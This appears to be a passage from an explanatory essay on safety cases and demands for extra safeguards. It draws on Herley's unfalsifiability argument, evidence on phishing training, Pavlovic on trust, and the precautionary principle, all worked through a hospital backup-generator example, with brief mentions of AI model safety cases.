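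In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, although trying to do so improved the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters (doubts about the argument) to investigate first, but it helps only with doubts that somebody has already raised.

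Critics object to how people build safety cases and to what the cases leave out. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues argued in 2025 that a safety case for an AI system should cover the whole system and the setting where people use it. If a hospital let a model schedule its fuel deliveries, it would learn little about the risk of an empty tank from a safety case about stolen data, even if the red team had done its work well.

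## Why a demand for one more safeguard cannot be refuted

Nobody can prove that a plan has no unconsidered failure modes, so "you may have overlooked something" is a fair reply to anyone who says a plan is good enough. But the same reply can justify any precaution. Suppose that after the blackout a member of the hospital's board says the building will not be safe without a third generator. The engineers point to the thirteen entries on their list and to their test record, and the board member replies that the engineers thought the list was complete last time too. This is true, but it would be equally true if the hospital already had three generators and someone wanted a fourth.

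### Necessary and sufficient safeguards

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examines such demands in computer security, where experts often tell people they must take some precaution to be secure. He begins with the claim that someone will guess a six-character password. If the claim has no deadline, a successful guess verifies it, but years without one do not refute it, because someone could still guess the password later. Herley had used such a password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

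If "secure" means that no harm will ever happen, observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. This matters for two claims that people make about a safeguard X:

- "X is sufficient for security" means that every system with X is secure. One successful attack on a system with X refutes it.
- "X is necessary for security" means that every system without X is insecure. To refute it, somebody would have to find a secure system without X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

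Popper's asymmetry applies to safeguards. One blackout with both generators in use would refute the claim that two are enough. But the hospital could go any number of years without a blackout, and that wouldn't refute the claim that it needs three.

Safeguards therefore tend to accumulate, because a new attack gives people a reason to add one but, on Herley's account, no observation could justify removing one. People also have no good way to rank the safeguards they have. Herley cites a survey in which 231 computer security experts differed widely on which advice to ordinary users was important.

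Neither redefining security nor proving that a safeguard is necessary solves this problem. Security engineers can define security as meeting a set of goals, such as having passwords of at least eight characters. Anyone can check whether a system meets them, but the definition does not show that people who meet the goals suffer less harm. Engineers can also prove that a safeguard is necessary, given certain assumptions about attackers. If they wrongly assume that attackers cannot solve some mathematical problem, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but nothing will ever reveal a wrong assumption that attackers can steal the password file. Herley points out that the assumptions that make safeguards necessary are of this second kind, about what attackers can do.

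### A hundred passwords

Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a thief who steals one password from getting into the other accounts. Herley considers someone who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts, each with a random 40-bit password, equivalent to the results of 40 coin tosses. The passwords contain 4,000 bits. Remembering which password belongs to which account adds log₂(100!), or about 525, bits, because there are 100! ways to match them. Memorising all 4,525 random bits is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

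The absurd result depends on a second rule, that people should never write their passwords down. A password manager, a program that stores passwords, can hold all hundred, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require the services they cover to let people use one. But this supports Herley's general point that several safeguards can each be sufficient against one danger but impossible to combine. Putting the hospital's fuel tank on the roof would protect it from floods, and burying it under the car park would protect the wards from a fuel fire. If both were necessary, no place for the tank would be acceptable. Once the engineers see that each is only one way of dealing with one danger, they can look for a place that deals with both, such as a raised platform away from the building.

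Unnecessary safeguards also differ in the time and effort they take. Proving a property of a program is mostly one-time work, whereas a password rule takes a little of every user's time for as long as it is in force.

### Whether evidence can count against a safeguard

People often make the weaker claim that a safeguard improves security. Herley describes three ways to defend this claim even if people who use the safeguard and people who don't fare equally well. The safeguard may matter only when something else fails, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now and may come back to this one. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to reveal a difference. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year, and a safeguard prevents it completely. A million users without the safeguard would still have a 37 per cent chance of having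 no victims that year.

Each defence can be correct. Herley would require people who recommend a safeguard to state the conditions under which it should make an observable difference. For lifeboats, we would compare ships that sink with them to ships that sink without them. The conditions have to be definite, because if the condition is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", a defender can always say that the attackers so far were not motivated enough.

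The board member could meet this requirement by claiming that one generator cannot power the whole building while the other is away for repair. The engineers can test this by switching one off at the time of highest demand. If the lights stay on, the board member needs a different reason for wanting a third generator.

Evidence can, however, make it improbable that a safeguard does much good without deductively refuting the claim that it does. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report an eight-month randomised experiment at a large healthcare organisation. They sent more than 19,500 employees ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to trick people into giving away passwords. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing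 Scams*, employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual training were not significantly less likely to be fooled. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the overall reduction at only 1.7 per cent.

An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a large benefit from the training, so its failure to find one is good evidence that there wasn't one. Someone could still insist that the training will one day stop a disastrous email. Nobody can refute that, but an organisation can decide how to spend its employees' time without refuting it.

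Some safeguards do get removed. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* traces the rule that passwords must mix letters, digits and special characters to advice from the late 1970s. The same advice told system designers to store passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to check whether the rule was working. Later studies found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. Another experiment found that when an organisation forced people to change their passwords, attackers could easily guess many of the new ones from the old. NIST now forbids the character rule and routine password changes, but requires a change when there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password.

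Herley's statement that no observation can argue a safeguard out is therefore right about deductive refutation, but it understates what evidence can do. He partly accepts this. Schneier (2016) replied in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that people can compare the cost-effectiveness of safeguards, although doing so is difficult. Herley agreed in the comments that they should do so more often, but added that this will not get far if people let the appeal to a sufficiently motivated attacker outweigh a lack of any improvement.

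The strength of the evidence against a safeguard depends mainly on how common the harm is. Suppose a third generator is either useless or would prevent a blackout that otherwise has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year. The probability of ten years without such a blackout is 0.82 if the generator would be useful and 1 if it would not. Someone who began with a 0.5 probability that it would be useful should therefore lower it only to 0.45. But if a hundred similar hospitals with two generators each had gone ten years without such a blackout, when about twenty would be expected if a third generator were useful, then a third generator would almost certainly be useless to hospitals of this kind. The insurer may have such records.

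The board can also reject a safeguard that works. Herley and van Oorschot observe that if the only goal is to minimise risk, people should never omit a safeguard. They suggest minimising the sum of the risk and the cost of defence instead. Suppose the board would pay £2 million to avoid one such blackout, counting the harm to patients. If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 50 each year, preventing it is worth up to £40,000 a year. If a third generator costs £60,000 a year, the board can decline it even if it accepts everything the board member says about its benefits.

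### Security claims with a limited lifetime

Dusko Pavlovic's *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same asymmetry. It compares the claim that a system is secure to a scientific theory, which people replace with a better one when a test refutes it. Cryptographers already accept that every secret key has a lifetime, and Pavlovic thinks they should accept that every security claim has one too.

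His argument concerns claims that a system is secure, which Herley agrees an attack can refute. It does not help anyone remove unnecessary safeguards, because an attack never refutes the claim that a safeguard is needed. A hospital could still give its safeguards a lifetime too, with each approval lapsing after five years unless somebody made the case for it again. An old safeguard would then no longer stay in place just because nobody could refute the need for it. But a necessary safeguard could also lapse, because the people who remember why it was introduced may have left by then.

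Pavlovic also suggests treating trust in a system as a hypothesis, with a rule set in advance for when to give it up. In an example adapted to the hospital, a trustworthy generator starts normally 98 per cent of the time, starts slowly 1 per cent of the time, stalls 0.5 per cent of the time and fails to start 0.5 per cent of the time. After a test, the engineers add up the probabilities of every result at least as unlikely as the one they saw. If the total is below a chosen limit, they stop trusting the generator and investigate, without needing to know what might be wrong. For a slow start the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per cent, so with a limit of 5 per cent one slow start is enough. A trustworthy generator tested monthly would cause a false alarm about once every four years.

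### The precautionary principle

Pavlovic contrasts trusting people until they prove untrustworthy with distrusting them until they prove trustworthy. Environmental policy has a similar dispute over who should bear the burden of proof. The precautionary principle says that people should act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a cautious version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A statement from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, goes further and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

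The Rio version is compatible with ordinary decision theory, which also considers merely possible harms. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects to the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and ignore others. For example, they may worry about a new technology and forget the dangers of nature or of the technology it would replace.

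The third generator would bring more fuel into the building and add wiring to the transfer switch, and the engineers cannot prove that they have thought of everything that could go wrong with these. "You may have overlooked something" is therefore as good an argument against adding the generator as for adding it.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend a limited version of the principle as a rule for people who know from experience that they overlook things. If most surprises are unpleasant, counting only the known risks makes poorly understood projects look better than they are, and a cautious rule can offset this bias. To avoid Sunstein's objection, they apply the rule only where there is a secure option, meaning one not open to surprises.

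Their strong form excludes every course of action that could bring an unfavourable surprise, which can be absurdly cautious. Suppose the hospital is considering a gas turbine that would be worth £500,000 if there are no surprises, and a £100,000 study would reveal any serious hazard. The study might lead the hospital to abandon the turbine and lose the £100,000. That would be an unfavourable surprise, so the strong form excludes even the study.

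The modified form allows a risky course if it includes a fallback that limits the loss to less than the expected gain. The hospital can pay for the study and then buy the turbine only if the study finds nothing. It gains £400,000 if there is no hazard and loses £100,000 if there is one. With p for the probability of a hazard, the expected result is

£400,000 × (1 − p) − £100,000 × p

which is positive as long as p is below 0.8. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. As the example shows, it can do better even when a surprise is fairly likely.

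The result assumes that the study always finds the hazard. Suppose p is 0.2 and a missed hazard would cost the hospital £5 million overall. The plan is still worth about £202,000 on average if the study finds nine hazards out of ten, but it loses £190,000 on average if the study finds only half. The fallback's value therefore depends on the study's detection power, which is hard to know for hazards that nobody has described.

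The assumption that a secure option exists is also hard to satisfy. A regulator who can refuse a new factory on a well-understood stretch of river may come close to having one. The hospital does not, because the software fault showed that its existing generators can have unforeseen problems too. Grant and Quiggin's defence therefore works against Sunstein's objection only where leaving things as they are is reasonably safe.

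Their model also supports putting the burden of proof on the proponent. If a regulator approves unstudied projects, a developer has no reason to pay for a study, since it can only lead to a rejection. If the regulator rejects them, a study may be the developer's only way to get approval. The hospital's board could refuse to consider a turbine until the supplier has paid for an independent study. This makes a search more likely, but the board still has to decide how much searching is enough.

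### Acting without a complete list

The board can use several methods that do not require a complete list. Some make decisions easier without making patients safer, while others protect patients against failures nobody has thought of.

| Method | Does it protect against unlisted failures? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with a deadline and a scope | No | Somebody checks the claim and renews it when it expires |
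| A rule for when to stop searching | No | Further searches would be about as productive as recent ones |
| A safety margin | Yes, if the failure uses up something the hospital has in reserve | The reserve is large enough, and the same failure does not destroy it |
| Monitoring | Yes, if the failure has a visible effect before it does serious harm | Somebody notices and can respond in time |
| A reversible step | Yes, if the failure appears while the hospital can still go back | The old arrangement still works |

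Instead of saying "the plan is safe", the engineers could tell the board that until the end of next year, with the present software, the system will restore power within fifteen seconds in any outage of up to six hours. A single slow start could refute this claim. The board would also know that it should ask again after next year ends or the software changes, and that the claim does not cover longer outages.

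A stopping rule compares the value of searching further with its cost. Suppose a month of looking for new failure modes costs £20,000, and finding a serious one is worth £100,000. If engineers made such a discovery in two of the past ten months, Laplace's rule gives a 3/12 chance of another next month. Searching for that month is then worth £25,000, so they should continue. After four more months without a discovery, the chance is 3/16 and a month is worth £18,750, so they should stop. There would still be a 19 per cent chance of finding something the next month, so stopping does not show that the list is complete. The rule also applies only to the kind of search they have been doing, and an outsider with different knowledge might still be worth paying for. Under Grant and Quiggin's Small World Principle, they could stop sooner for short and simple tasks.

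To add a safety margin, the engineers need to know what might run out but not why. Storing fuel for six days instead of three protects the hospital against a blocked road, a strike or a bankrupt supplier, even if no one has listed those risks. The extra fuel doesn't help if a fault stops the engines from burning it.

Monitoring is best at catching unlisted failures when it measures the result that matters. A low-voltage alarm in an operating theatre will detect any failure that cuts the theatre's power, while a temperature alarm on a generator detects only overheating. An alarm is little help if the batteries last only a few seconds, but larger ones would give staff time to act on it.

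The hospital could also have limited the damage from the software fault by taking a reversible step, such as updating one controller and leaving the other alone for a few months. Only one generator would then have locked, even if no test in those months had revealed the fault, because the other would still have been running the old software. The drawback is that when an update repairs a known fault, the controller left alone keeps that fault for longer.

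These methods give the board a better way to judge the request for a third generator. A third generator of the same make, running the same software, would have locked with the other two on the night of the blackout. Even though nobody had thought of the fault, an older, manually started model could have kept the operating theatres lit if somebody on the night shift had known how to start it.
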